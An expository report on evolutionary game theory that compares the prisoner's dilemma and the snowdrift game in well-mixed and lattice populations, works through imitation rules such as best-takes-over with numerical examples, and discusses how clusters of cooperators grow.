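# The snowdrift game and the prisoner's dilemma under best-takes-over and other imitation rules

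## The prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game in a population without structure

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each depends on what others do. A game specifies the moves open to each player and the payoffs from every combination of moves. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave game theory its mathematical form in 1944. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price treated payoffs as reproductive success, so that moves with higher payoffs become more common without anyone reasoning about them. The same mathematics covers learning, where people copy those who do well.

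Much of the field studies cooperation, in which one individual gives something up and another benefits. Most of that work uses two small games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the partner does. In the snowdrift game, also called hawk-dove or chicken, the best reply is the opposite of the partner's move.

The difference between the two games looks slight, but they produced different results when researchers put the players on a grid and let them copy successful neighbours. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators often survived on the grid when they would otherwise have died out. In the snowdrift game, some simulations found more cooperation on the grid than off it, and others found less. Much of this disagreement comes from the rule for copying, especially the best-takes-over rule, under which each player adopts the strategy of the highest earner among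 itself and its neighbours. To judge whether a grid helps or harms cooperation, we need to know how much cooperation there would be without it, which we can work out for both games with a few lines of algebra.

### The two games in benefits and costs

*Cooperation in structured populations* (Hauert, 2004) illustrates the snowdrift game with two drivers trapped by a blizzard on either side of a snowdrift, unable to talk to each other. Each can shovel (cooperate) or stay in the warm car (defect). Getting home is worth b to each driver, and clearing the drift takes c in labour, with b > c > 0. If both shovel, they split the work and each gets b - c/2. If only one shovels, both get home, but the one who shovelled gets b - c and the other gets b. If neither shovels, both stay stuck and get 0.

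In the prisoner's dilemma, written with the same letters, a cooperator pays c and the whole benefit b goes to the partner. Nothing comes back from one's own good deed. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, set the two payoff matrices side by side, with each entry showing what the player choosing the row receives:

| | Prisoner's dilemma: partner cooperates | Prisoner's dilemma: partner defects | Snowdrift: partner cooperates | Snowdrift: partner defects |
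|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b - c | -c | b - c/2 | b - c |
| Defect | b | 0 | b | 0 |

Game theorists label these payoffs R (the reward for mutual cooperation), T (the temptation to defect against a cooperator), S (the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector) and P (the punishment for mutual defection). The prisoner's dilemma has the ranking T > R > P > S and the snowdrift game T > R > S > P. The rankings differ only in the order of S and P, which changes the best reply to a defector. A prisoner facing a defector does better to defect and lose nothing than to cooperate and lose c, while a driver facing someone who will not shovel does better to shovel and get b - c than to stay stuck.

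The snowdrift game therefore depends on the job being worth doing alone. As Doebeli and Hauert note, if c lies between b and 2b, a lone shoveller is worse off than if both players had waited for spring, so S falls below P and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

Biologists became interested in the snowdrift game partly because it fits cases where the cooperator also benefits from what it produces. Hauert's *Mathematical Models of Cooperation* gives the example of *Staphylococcus* bacteria that secrete an enzyme that destroys penicillin. Making the enzyme uses resources, and it protects neighbouring bacteria too. A bacterium gains by making less of the enzyme when its neighbours produce it, but must make the enzyme to survive when none of them do.

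In the hawk-dove version, two players compete for something worth G. Two doves share it and get G/2 each. A hawk that meets a dove takes all of G, and the dove retreats with nothing. Two hawks fight until one is injured and loses C, so each gets (G - C)/2 on average. The game assumes that C > G. Playing dove counts as cooperation, and the payoffs then fall in the snowdrift order: T = G, R = G/2, S = 0 and P = (G - C)/2, which is negative. Chicken has the same ranking. In that game, two drivers race towards each other, and swerving is the cooperative move.

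### Reducing four payoffs to one number

Snowdrift papers tend to write the payoffs in terms of b and c, and hawk-dove papers in terms of G and C. To compare their results, one has to put the payoffs on a common scale by subtracting P from all four and then dividing by R - P. Mutual defection is then worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1.

In the snowdrift game P is already 0, so only the division by b - c/2 remains. It gives

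T = b/(b - c/2) = 1 + c/(2b - c)

S = (b - c)/(b - c/2) = 1 - c/(2b - c).

Subtracting (G - C)/2 from the hawk-dove payoffs T, R, S and P gives (C + G)/2, C/2, (C - G)/2 and 0. Dividing these by C/2 gives T = 1 + G/C and S = 1 - G/C. The two games are then the same game with one free parameter, r.

| Game | T | R | S | P | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 + r | 1 | -r | 0 | c/(b - c) |
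| Snowdrift | 1 + r | 1 | 1 - r | 0 | c/(2b - c) |
| Hawk-dove | 1 + r | 1 | 1 - r | 0 | G/C |

In the snowdrift game, r is each driver's share of the labour, c/2, divided by the net gain from working together, b - c/2. It ranges from near 0, when shovelling takes almost no effort, to near 1, when a lone shoveller gains almost nothing. In the hawk-dove game, r is the prize divided by the injury, G/C. A snowdrift simulation at c/(2b - c) = 0.3 and a hawk-dove simulation at G/C = 0.3 therefore use the same game.

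At equal r, the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game have the same temptation, 1 + r. They differ only in S, the payoff to a cooperator who meets a defector, and that difference is exactly 1.

The rescaling is harmless in the standard theory, where only differences between payoffs matter. Subtracting a constant changes everyone's payoff equally, and dividing all payoffs by a constant changes only the speed of evolution. The rescaling is also harmless for best-takes-over, provided everyone has the same number of neighbours. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, point out that some copying rules are more sensitive to such changes. When players copy others in proportion to their payoffs, adding a constant to every payoff shrinks the relative differences and so weakens selection.

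### What two players should do

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The prisoner's dilemma has one, in which both players defect. Both would prefer mutual cooperation, but each would then gain by defecting.

The snowdrift game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one player cooperates and the other defects, and neither gains by switching. If the shoveller stopped, he would be stuck, and if the idler started, he would only take on work. In the third, the mixed equilibrium, each player chooses at random with a fixed probability. If a player's partner cooperates with probability q, then on the common scale cooperating earns q + (1 - q)(1 - r) on average and defecting earns q(1 + r). These are equal when q = 1 - r, so in the mixed equilibrium each player cooperates with probability 1 - r. Tomassini, Luthi and Giacobini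 describe this equilibrium in hawk-dove terms in *Hawks and Doves on Small-World Networks*, where each player chooses hawk with probability G/C and dove with probability 1 - G/C.

The equilibria in which one player shovels and the other doesn't require some way to decide who shovels. A large population of interchangeable strangers has no such way, so only the mixed equilibrium remains. Maynard Smith gave this equilibrium a second interpretation that matters for the rest of this report, in which a share 1 - r of the population always cooperates and the rest always defect, rather than each individual cooperating with probability 1 - r. Under both interpretations, a randomly chosen opponent cooperates with probability 1 - r.

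### The replicator equation

Nothing so far shows that a population reaches an equilibrium. The replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978, describes how the share of each strategy changes over time. It assumes a well-mixed population, a large one in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

Let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and a defector with probability 1 - x, so its average payoff U is

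U = xR + (1 - x)S.

A defector's average payoff V is

V = xT + (1 - x)P.

The population as a whole averages W = xU + (1 - x)V. The replicator equation makes the growth rate of cooperators equal to their advantage over that average:

dx/dt = x(U - W) = x(1 - x)(U - V).

The share of cooperators, x, stays constant when nobody cooperates (x = 0), when everybody cooperates (x = 1), and at any mixture where U = V.

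In the prisoner's dilemma, no mixture of cooperators and defectors is an equilibrium. A cooperator earns xb - c on average and a defector earns xb, so a cooperator always earns c less, whatever the fraction x of cooperators. On the common scale the equation becomes dx/dt = -rx(1 - x), which is negative for every x between 0 and 1, so even a population that starts with 99% cooperators evolves to universal defection.

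For the snowdrift game, put R = 1 and P = 0 into the expressions for U and V:

U - V = S - x(S + T - 1).

This is zero at x = S/(S + T - 1). With S = 1 - r and T = 1 + r the denominator equals 1, so the mixture has a share 1 - r of cooperators, the same value as the mixed Nash equilibrium. The whole equation shrinks to

dx/dt = x(1 - x)(1 - r - x).

The last factor explains why the mixture is stable. It is positive when the share of cooperators is below 1 - r, so the share grows, and negative when the share is above 1 - r, so the share shrinks. This happens because a player does best by doing the opposite of their partner. When shovellers are scarce, most partners are idlers, so shovelling earns a higher payoff on average. When shovellers are plentiful, most partners will do the work, so staying in the car earns more. Both types therefore persist from any starting mix.

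### A worked example

In *Human cooperation in social dilemmas*, Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues (2007) describe an experiment in which students played a snowdrift game with b = 300 and c = 200. A player earns 300 for defecting against a cooperator, 200 for mutual cooperation, 100 for cooperating with a defector, and 0 for mutual defection. These values give r = 200/(600 - 200) = 0.5, so half of a well-mixed population should cooperate.

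If the population instead starts with 40% cooperators, a cooperator earns an average of 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 100 = 140 and a defector earns 0.4 × 300 = 120, so cooperation spreads. With 60% cooperators, a cooperator averages 160 and a defector 180, so cooperation declines. At 50%, both types average 150.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the benefit b was 400 and the cost c was 100, so the payoffs were T = 400, R = 300, P = 0 and S = -100. When half the population cooperates, a cooperator averages 100 and a defector 200. Defectors also earn 100 more than cooperators at every other mix, so the share of cooperators keeps falling.

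Everyone earns 150 in the snowdrift mixture, less than the 200 that everyone would earn if all cooperated. The mixture falls short of full cooperation for every r between 0 and 1. On the common scale, the average payoff in a population with a share x of cooperators is 1 - (1 - x)², which rises until x = 1. At the mixture, where x = 1 - r, it is 1 - r². The loss is therefore only 1% when shovelling takes little effort (r = 0.1), but 81% at r = 0.9. The snowdrift game is milder than the prisoner's dilemma, but it is still a dilemma because individual advantage keeps the population from earning what full cooperation would bring.

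### How far the benchmark reaches

Most simulation papers on the snowdrift game compare results with the line 1 - r. Points above it count as evidence that structure promotes cooperation, and points below it as evidence that structure inhibits it. That reading needs some care, because a simulation can break more than one of the assumptions behind the line at once.

Roca and colleagues list four assumptions: an infinitely large population, random meetings, no mutation, and change in proportion to differences in payoff. On a grid, meetings are not random. If players always copy the best earner, change is also not proportional, since the size of the best earner's lead makes no difference. When such a simulation departs from 1 - r, the grid and the copying rule may both be responsible. For similar reasons, Tomassini and colleagues warn against expecting their simulations of 2,500 players to follow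 1 - r closely.

A finite population can stay near the predicted mixture of cooperators and defectors for a long time, although chance must eventually eliminate one of the types, which cannot return without mutation. Roca and colleagues studied this in a snowdrift game with a predicted mixture of about 19% cooperators. Players reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, and each newcomer replaced a random individual. When players met many partners between replacements, the time to extinction grew exponentially with population size, and the population spent nearly all of that time close to the predicted mixture.

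When only a single game took place before each replacement, however, defectors soon took over. Only games between a cooperator and a defector can then change the population, and the defector always earns more in them. The mixture is stable only if players' earnings reflect the make-up of the population rather than one chance meeting.

### The S-T plane

With R = 1 and P = 0, every game of this kind is a point on a map with T along one axis and S along the other. The lines T = 1 and S = 0 cut the map into four quarters:

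- Harmony (T < 1, S > 0): cooperating pays more whatever the partner does, and everyone ends up cooperating.
- Stag hunt (T < 1, S < 0): the best reply is to match the partner, so the population ends in full cooperation or full defection according to where it starts.
- Snowdrift (T > 1, S > 0): the best reply is the opposite move, and cooperators and defectors coexist.
- Prisoner's dilemma (T > 1, S < 0): defecting always pays more, and cooperators disappear.

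The expression S/(S + T - 1) also applies to the stag hunt, but there it gives a threshold: cooperators take over if their initial share is above it and vanish if their share is below it. Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, notes that payoffs in the snowdrift quarter have the snowdrift ranking only while S is below 1. Above 1, cooperating with a defector gives a higher payoff than mutual cooperation, and the game has other names, although the two types still coexist. Hauert's maps put S on the horizontal axis, where Roca and colleagues put T. The snowdrift quarter is at the upper right in both, but the prisoner's dilemma is at the upper left in Hauert's maps and at the lower right in those of Roca and colleagues, with harmony in the opposite corner.

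The snowdrift games with a single parameter r occupy only a line on this map, from T = 1, S = 1 to T = 2, S = 0. The matching prisoner's dilemmas lie on a parallel line that starts at T = 1, S = 0. Most early studies varied the payoffs along one such line, so their findings may not hold elsewhere in the same quarter.

### Populations with structure

Researchers represent a structured population as a network, also called a graph. Each player is a node, and a link joins two players who play against each other. A player's neighbourhood is the set of players linked to it. The well-mixed population corresponds to a network in which every player is linked to every other.

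The oldest and most common structure is the square lattice, a grid with one player on each site. In the von Neumann neighbourhood, a player meets the four players whose sites share a side with its own. The Moore neighbourhood adds the four diagonal sites, for a total of eight. Simulations usually join opposite edges of the grid so that no player is on a border.

A random graph has no spatial structure, because its links join pairs of players picked at random. Some players therefore have more neighbours than others. To remove that difference, Roca and colleagues also used homogeneous random networks, in which every player has the same number of randomly chosen neighbours. In scale-free networks the difference is larger, because a few players have an unusually large number of links.

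Lattices and random graphs differ most in clustering, the degree to which a player's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. The clustering coefficient is the fraction of pairs of a player's neighbours that are linked. On a lattice with Moore neighbourhoods, a player's eight neighbours form 28 pairs, of which 12 are linked, so the coefficient is 3/7. With von Neumann neighbourhoods it is zero, because none of the four neighbours are linked to each other. In the random graphs of Tomassini and colleagues, which have 2,500 players with eight neighbours on average, the coefficient is about 0.003.

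Small-world networks lie between lattices and random graphs. Tomassini and colleagues made theirs from a Moore lattice by replacing each link, with a small probability p, by one between two randomly chosen players. The lattice is unchanged at p = 0 and becomes a random graph at p = 1. When p is a few per cent, the new links bring distant players within a few steps of each other, while the clustering stays close to the original lattice's.

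## The best-takes-over rule and the other imitation rules

In each round of a simulation on these networks, each player plays the game with its neighbours, and then some or all players use an update rule to decide whether to change strategy. Under an imitation rule, a player either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, so a strategy that has died out cannot return.

The choice of imitation rule can determine whether cooperation survives. In *Other types of neighborhoods and other decision rules*, a chapter of a programming textbook, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024) ran the same prisoner's dilemma on a grid under five such rules. About 90% of the players cooperated in the long run under best-takes-over, and none did under the other four.

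### Best-takes-over

One round of best-takes-over has four steps:

1. Every player plays the game once with each neighbour, using the same strategy against all of them.
2. Each player adds up its payoffs, or averages them.
3. Each player compares its result with those of its neighbours.
4. The player adopts the strategy of the highest earner in this group, which may be the player itself.

With synchronous updating, all players carry out step 4 at the same time. With asynchronous updating, one randomly chosen player does so, and later decisions use payoffs that reflect its change. Hauert uses total payoffs, while Tomassini and colleagues use averages, but this makes no difference when all players have the same number of neighbours. Some early studies of the prisoner's dilemma on grids let each player play against itself, but Tomassini and colleagues do not.

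The name "best takes over" comes from Hauert. Roca and colleagues call the rule "unconditional imitation" or "follow the best", and Izquierdo and colleagues call it "imitate the best neighbor".

Take a snowdrift game with r = 0.5, so that T = 1.5, R = 1, S = 0.5 and P = 0, on a square lattice with Moore neighbourhoods. Cooperators fill one half of the grid and defectors the other, with a straight border between them that runs along a row. Total payoffs then depend only on a player's distance from the border:

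| Player | Cooperating neighbours | Defecting neighbours | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator behind the border | 8 | 0 | 8 × 1 = 8 |
| Cooperator on the border | 5 | 3 | 5 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 6.5 |
| Defector on the border | 3 | 5 | 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 |
| Defector behind the border | 0 | 8 | 0 |

A border defector compares nine players: three cooperators with 6.5 each, three border defectors (itself included) with 4.5 each, and three defectors behind them with 0 each. The cooperators earn the most, so the defector becomes a cooperator with certainty. A border cooperator has three cooperators behind it with 8 each, so it stays a cooperator. If everyone updates at once, the border moves one row into the defectors' half and remains straight.

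A player looks only at its neighbours, but their payoffs depend on their own neighbours. Hauert counts 25 sites that can affect a player's next move when neighbourhoods are Moore, and 13 when they are von Neumann.

### Ties

The best-takes-over rule must also specify what happens when a cooperator and a defector share the highest payoff. In Hauert's version, the player keeps its old strategy. Tomassini and colleagues and the textbook's program instead pick one of the top earners at random. In Roca and colleagues' version, a player switches only if its best neighbour earned strictly more than it did. This settles a tie between a player and a neighbour, but not one between two neighbours with different strategies.

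At r = 5/6, a border defector earns 3 × 11/6 = 5.5 and a border cooperator earns 5 + 3 × 1/6 = 5.5. Under Hauert's version, the defector stays a defector and the border does not move. Under the random draw, three of the six top earners in the defector's neighbourhood are cooperators, so each border defector becomes a cooperator with probability 1/2 and the border becomes ragged.

For most values of r, a cooperator and a defector can never have equal totals, but some of the round values often used in simulations produce ties. At r = 0.5, for example, a cooperator with a single cooperating neighbour earns 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, the same as a border defector.

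### The replicator rule

Under the replicator rule, player i picks one neighbour j at random. If W stands for a player's payoff, i copies j with probability

(W_j - W_i)/Φ if W_j > W_i, and 0 otherwise.

The constant Φ keeps the probability from exceeding 1. Roca and colleagues set it to the number of neighbours times the gap between the largest and the smallest payoff in a single game. In the snowdrift game, Φ is 8(1 + r), or 12 in the example. Tomassini and colleagues divide the difference in average payoffs by (G + C)/2, which is 1 + r on the common scale, so the probabilities are the same.

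The border defector picks a cooperator with probability 3/8 and then copies it with probability (6.5 - 4.5)/12 = 1/6. It therefore becomes a cooperator with probability 1/16, or about 0.06. The border cooperator never changes, because the defectors it might pick all earned less.

Economists call this rule proportional imitation, and Hauert calls it "imitate the better". It is easily confused with "imitate if better", under which a player copies a randomly picked neighbour whenever that neighbour earned more, however small the difference. Under that rule, the border defector would change with probability 3/8. Roca and colleagues also use a "multiple replicator rule", under which a player checks all its neighbours at once. For each of the three cooperators, the border defector has a 5/6 probability of not copying it, so it changes with probability 1 - (5/6)³, or about 0.42.

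### Proportional updating

Under proportional updating, a player considers its whole neighbourhood, itself included, and copies player j with probability

W_j / (sum of W over the neighbourhood).

For the border defector, the three cooperators together earn 3 × 6.5 = 19.5 out of 19.5 + 3 × 4.5 + 0 = 33, so it becomes a cooperator with probability 19.5/33 ≈ 0.59. For the border cooperator, the three defectors together earn 13.5 out of 24 + 19.5 + 13.5 = 57, so it becomes a defector with probability 13.5/57 ≈ 0.24. Neither best-takes-over nor the replicator rule allows this second change, in which a player copies someone who earned less.

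The formula does not work if payoffs are negative, and authors handle this differently. Roca and colleagues subtract a constant only when S is negative, which leaves the snowdrift game unchanged. Tomassini and colleagues, who use the hawk-dove payoffs, add C to every payoff. After rescaling, each payoff is 1 + r higher than on the common scale. In the example, this adds 12 to every player's total, and the two probabilities become 55.5/141 = 0.39 and 49.5/165 = 0.30. Both are now closer to 1/3, the probability if the player copied one of the nine at random.

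Roca and colleagues call proportional updating the "Moran-like" or "death-birth" rule, after a model of reproduction in biology. *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses "death-birth" only for a version that ignores the player's own payoff. Under that version, the border defector's payoff of 4.5 would not count, and its probability of becoming a cooperator would rise from 0.59 to 0.68.

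### The Fermi rule

The Fermi rule takes its name from a formula in physics. A player again picks one neighbour at random, and copies it with probability

1/(1 + exp[-β(W_j - W_i)]).

The number β is the intensity of selection. Many papers write it as 1/K, where K is the amount of noise. At β = 0 the player ignores payoffs and copies with probability 1/2. When β is large, the player almost always copies a better neighbour and almost never a worse one, as under "imitate if better".

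The result always lies between 0 and 1, so the rule needs no constant like Φ. *Evolution of Cooperation on Spatially Embedded Networks* (2012) mentions this advantage and reports results close to those of the replicator rule for β between 1 and 10. The model in *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks* (2026) uses K = 0.1, which means β = 10.

With K = 0.1 and average payoffs, a border cooperator earns 2/8 = 0.25 more than a border defector. The defector becomes a cooperator with probability 3/8 × 0.92 = 0.35, and the cooperator becomes a defector with probability 3/8 × 0.08 = 0.03. With total payoffs the difference is 2, and at the same K the probabilities are 0.375 and practically 0. The effect of a given K therefore depends heavily on whether the players total or average their payoffs.

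| Rule | Border defector becomes a cooperator | Border cooperator becomes a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Best-takes-over | 1 | 0 |
| Replicator rule | 0.06 | 0 |
| Proportional updating, no shift | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Proportional updating, every payoff raised by 1 + r | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Fermi rule, average payoffs, K = 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

Cooperators spread on average under every rule in the table, but at very different speeds. Only best-takes-over keeps the border straight. Under the other rules, some border players change strategy and others don't, so players along the border earn different payoffs in the next round.

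### The order of payoffs and their size

Best-takes-over depends only on which payoff is highest, not on the size of the lead. At r = 0.8, the border cooperator earns 5.6 and the border defector 5.4. The defector still switches to cooperation with certainty under best-takes-over, but under the replicator rule the probability of switching falls to 3/8 × 0.2/14.4, or about 0.005, a twelfth of its value at r = 0.5.

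A small change in r therefore has no effect under best-takes-over unless it reverses the order of two payoffs or creates a tie. On a lattice, this can happen at only finitely many values of r, because a player's total payoff depends only on its own strategy and how many of its neighbours cooperate. The population's behaviour thus changes in steps as r increases.

The rule is also deterministic, apart from random tie-breaking. With synchronous updating, the starting pattern determines every later pattern, and repeated runs differ only because they start from different patterns.

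The abrupt switch from one strategy to the other makes the rule hard to analyse with calculus. In *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities*, Aydogmus (2026) replaces the ordinary derivative with a Boolean one, which is 1 if flipping one player's strategy would change another player's next move and 0 if not. Aydogmus then finds where small disturbances begin to spread by setting the payoffs of a competing cooperator and defector equal. Players in this model update synchronously and keep their strategy in a tie.

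*Evolutionary games on graphs*, a 2007 review by György Szabó and Gábor Fáth, describes a family of rules that ranges from proportional updating to best-takes-over. A player copies others in proportion to their payoff raised to a power k, which gives proportional updating at k = 1 and best-takes-over as k increases without limit. The border defector's probability of becoming a cooperator rises from 0.59 at k = 1 to 0.86 at k = 5 and 0.98 at k = 10. In the prisoner's dilemma that Izquierdo and colleagues simulated, cooperation was absent or nearly so for powers up to 5 and began to appear at higher ones. This suggests that cooperators survived there because players strongly favoured copying the top earner, and not just because they could see the whole neighbourhood.

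### Which rules lead to the replicator equation

Roca and colleagues credit Dirk Helbing with first showing that the replicator equation can arise from individuals who imitate each other. The derivation is short. In a large well-mixed population with a share x of cooperators, let cooperators earn U on average and defectors V, and suppose that U is larger. The player who updates is a defector with probability 1 - x, picks a cooperator with probability x, and copies it with probability (U - V)/Φ. No cooperator changes. Hence

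dx/dt = x(1 - x)(U - V)/Φ.

If V is larger, only cooperators change strategy, and the same formula holds with U - V now negative. This is the replicator equation, and Φ affects only the speed. A lattice simulation that uses the replicator rule therefore changes who meets whom but keeps the learning rule behind the 1 - r benchmark.

Proportional updating leads to a slightly different equation. The updating player ends up as a cooperator with probability xU/W, where W is now the population's average payoff, so

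dx/dt = xU/W - x = x(U - W)/W.

*Evolutionary games on graphs* identifies this as the form of the replicator equation associated with Maynard Smith. The population stops changing at the same mixtures as before, but how fast it changes depends on W.

Best-takes-over doesn't depend on the size of U - V, so it can't reduce to either equation. In a large population where everyone plays with and observes everyone else, cooperators earn more if r = 0.5 and 40% of players cooperate. If all players then update at once, everyone cooperates from the next round on. If the population starts with 60% cooperators, everyone defects instead. If players update one at a time, the share of cooperators moves towards 50% and then hovers around it, but the speed of this change doesn't depend on the size of the payoff difference. Best-takes-over can therefore move the share of cooperators away from 1 - r even without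 a grid.

### Adding a constant to every payoff

The replicator rule and the Fermi rule depend only on differences between payoffs, so adding a constant to every payoff does not change the probabilities they give, provided all players have the same number of neighbours. The same is true of best-takes-over but not of proportional updating. Multiplying all payoffs by a positive number leaves proportional updating unchanged but alters the Fermi rule unless β changes to compensate.

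The condition on the number of neighbours matters because players with more neighbours play more games. Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009) proved in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* that adding an amount a to every payoff raises player j's total payoff relative to player i's by a(k_j - k_i), where k is a player's number of neighbours. If every game pays 1 more, a player with 20 neighbours gains 20 and one with four neighbours gains 4, although the game is strategically the same. Using average payoffs avoids this problem but removes any advantage from playing more games.

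### What players need to know

Under best-takes-over, a player must see the payoffs of all its neighbours and recognise the highest, but need not know how much higher it is. Proportional updating requires the actual payoff amounts, measured from a meaningful zero. Under the replicator rule or the Fermi rule, a player must know its own payoff and that of one neighbour. The replicator rule also requires a limit on how far apart payoffs can be, which sets Φ.

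Wang and colleagues describe many imitation rules with two numbers: how many neighbours a player observes, s, and how much weight it gives its own payoff, θ. They turn each payoff u into a "fitness" F = exp(δu), where δ is the intensity of selection. Player i then copies an observed neighbour j with probability

(1 - θ)F_j / [(1 - θ)(sum of F over the s observed neighbours) + θsF_i].

With one observed neighbour and θ = 1/2, the formula becomes F_j/(F_j + F_i), which is the Fermi rule with β = δ. If a player observes all its neighbours and gives its own payoff the same weight as each of theirs, the formula is proportional updating with fitness in place of payoff. As δ goes to infinity, this second version becomes best-takes-over. Players respond sharply to payoffs under both best-takes-over and the Fermi rule with large β, but they see all their neighbours under best-takes-over and only one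 under the Fermi rule.

The economist Karl Schlag gave a reason for preferring proportional imitation when a player sees only one other person. *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (Schlag 1996) considers people who repeatedly choose among actions with uncertain payoffs, remember nothing from earlier rounds, and observe one other person's action and payoff each time. They want a rule that never lowers their expected payoff, whatever the odds of each action's payoffs.

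"Imitate if better" fails this test because it treats a lucky payoff like a reliable one. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 10. A safe action always pays 3, and a risky one pays 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 4. When a safe player and a risky player observe each other, the safe player switches with probability 0.4 and the risky player with probability 0.6, so on balance players move to the safe action, even though its average payoff is lower.

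Under proportional imitation, a player who sees someone earn more switches with probability equal to the payoff difference divided by 10. The safe player switches with probability 0.4 × 7/10 = 0.28 and the risky one with probability 0.6 × 3/10 = 0.18. The net movement towards the risky action is 0.10, which equals the difference in average payoffs divided by 10.

Schlag proved that this proportionality is necessary. People see only the payoffs that happen to occur, but a net response proportional to the difference between those payoffs is, on average, proportional to the difference in expected payoffs. Any other net response makes people worse off under some set of odds. Several rules avoid this under every set of odds and improve payoffs as fast as any such rule can, but proportional imitation is the only one in which nobody copies a person who earned less.

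The result doesn't directly apply to players who see several neighbours. In *Which One Should I Imitate?* (1999), Schlag considered people who observe two others and found that they must sometimes copy the second most successful, though less often than the most successful. This is a reason not to always copy the most successful player when luck affects payoffs.

On a lattice, payoffs depend on location rather than on luck of this kind. A defector surrounded by cooperators may earn a lot, but a neighbour who copies it may have far fewer cooperators to exploit. Schlag's proof assumes that an action gives everyone in the population the same odds of each payoff. That assumption fails on a lattice, so even proportional imitation can leave a player worse off there.

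## How groups of cooperators grow and shrink under best-takes-over

Much of the research on best-takes-over goes back to *Evolutionary games and spatial chaos*, a 1992 paper on the prisoner's dilemma by Martin Nowak and Robert May. They placed cooperators and defectors on a square lattice with Moore neighbourhoods and updated them all simultaneously using best-takes-over. Cooperators, who die out in a well-mixed population, survived indefinitely.

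In *Necessity and Chance*, the outline of a 1994 lecture, May gives the payoffs as R = 1, T = b and S = P = 0, where b is greater than 1. Because S = P, cooperating and defecting give the same payoff against a defector, so the game lies on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. May reports that making P slightly positive, which gives a true prisoner's dilemma, did not change the results qualitatively.

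Each player also played one game against itself, which May considers reasonable if a site represents an organised group rather than an individual. This game adds 1 to a cooperator's total and nothing to a defector's. The main findings hold without it, though at lower values of b.

When b was between 1.8 and 2, groups of cooperators and groups of defectors both grew, collided and broke apart, so the pattern never settled. The share of cooperators still stayed close to 0.318 from almost any starting pattern. *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games* (2023) finds the same chaotic range of b on a much larger lattice of 999 × 999 sites.

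Nowak and May estimated the figure of 0.318 for one special case, a single defector in an infinite grid of cooperators. After t rounds the defectors' region is 2t + 1 sites wide. Whenever t is a power of two, the region's outline is a closed square, which then grows at the corners and erodes along the sides. After i more rounds, about 4 × 2i × (2t + 1 - 2i) cooperators lie inside a square of side 2t + 1 + 2i. Averaging the cooperators' share of this square over the rounds up to the next power of two gives 12 ln 2 - 8, or about 0.318. May admits that nobody knew why the estimate also worked for irregular patterns.

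### When a flat edge advances

The limits of 1.8 and 2 come from comparing a few payoffs at the edges and corners of groups. At the straight border described earlier, on a Moore lattice without self-interaction, a border cooperator earns 5 + 3S and a border defector 3T. The cooperators therefore advance if

5 + 3S > 3T, or T < S + 5/3.

In the snowdrift game, the condition becomes 8 - 3r > 3 + 3r, so r must be below 5/6. In the prisoner's dilemma, it becomes 5 - 3r > 3 + 3r, so r must be below 1/3. With S = 0 and self-interaction, the border cooperator earns 6 instead of 5, and the condition is b < 2, Nowak and May's upper limit.

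Above these limits, a flat edge of cooperators stops advancing under best-takes-over, but defectors cannot push it back. Every cooperator on the border has a neighbour behind it that earns 8, and a border defector earns more than that only if T is above 8/3. In both games, T is at most 2 for r up to 1.

With von Neumann neighbourhoods, a group of cooperators is harder to extend at its corners than along its edges. An edge cooperator earns 3 + S, a corner cooperator earns 2 + 2S, and a defector next to either of them earns T. Hauert therefore uses the corner condition, T < 2 + 2S, for this lattice. It holds only for r < 1/3 in the prisoner's dilemma, the same limit as for the flat edge on the Moore lattice, but for every r below 1 in the snowdrift game.

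An advancing edge of cooperators doesn't always eliminate the defectors. Suppose a straight stripe of defectors lies between two fields of cooperators on the Moore lattice, and r is low enough for flat edges to advance. The stripe loses one row on each side per round, so a four-row stripe disappears in two rounds, while a five-row stripe shrinks to a single row. Each defector in a single row has six cooperating neighbours and earns 6T, while the cooperators next to the row each earn 5 + 3S.

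In the prisoner's dilemma, the defectors in this row always earn more than the cooperators beside them, so the row survives. It doesn't spread while r is below 1/3, because the cooperators beside it also have neighbours that earn 8, which is more than the 6T each defector earns. In the snowdrift game, the row disappears if r is below 2/9 and stays as it is between 2/9 and 1/3. Between 1/3 and 5/6, it widens to three rows, shrinks back to one, and repeats this forever.

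*Spatial Games* (Nowak, 2006) shows lines of defectors in simulations with S = 0 and no self-interaction. At b = 1.35, the defectors form a network of lines whose width alternates between one and three sites. At b = 1.55, the network is irregular and static, and cooperators still occupy most of the lattice.

### The 3 × 3 rule of thumb

A group of cooperators is secure if each member has a neighbour whose payoff no nearby defector can match. On the Moore lattice, the smallest square group with this property is a 3 × 3 block. The central player earns 8 and is next to every other member. A defector outside the block is next to at most three members and earns at most 3T.

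In a 2 × 2 block of cooperators, which has no such central player, each member earns 3 + 5S, while the defectors along its sides earn 2T. If 3 + 5S is larger, the block spreads in every direction, and if 2T is larger, it disappears in one round. The block therefore spreads when r < 6/7 in the snowdrift game and when r < 1/7 in the prisoner's dilemma.

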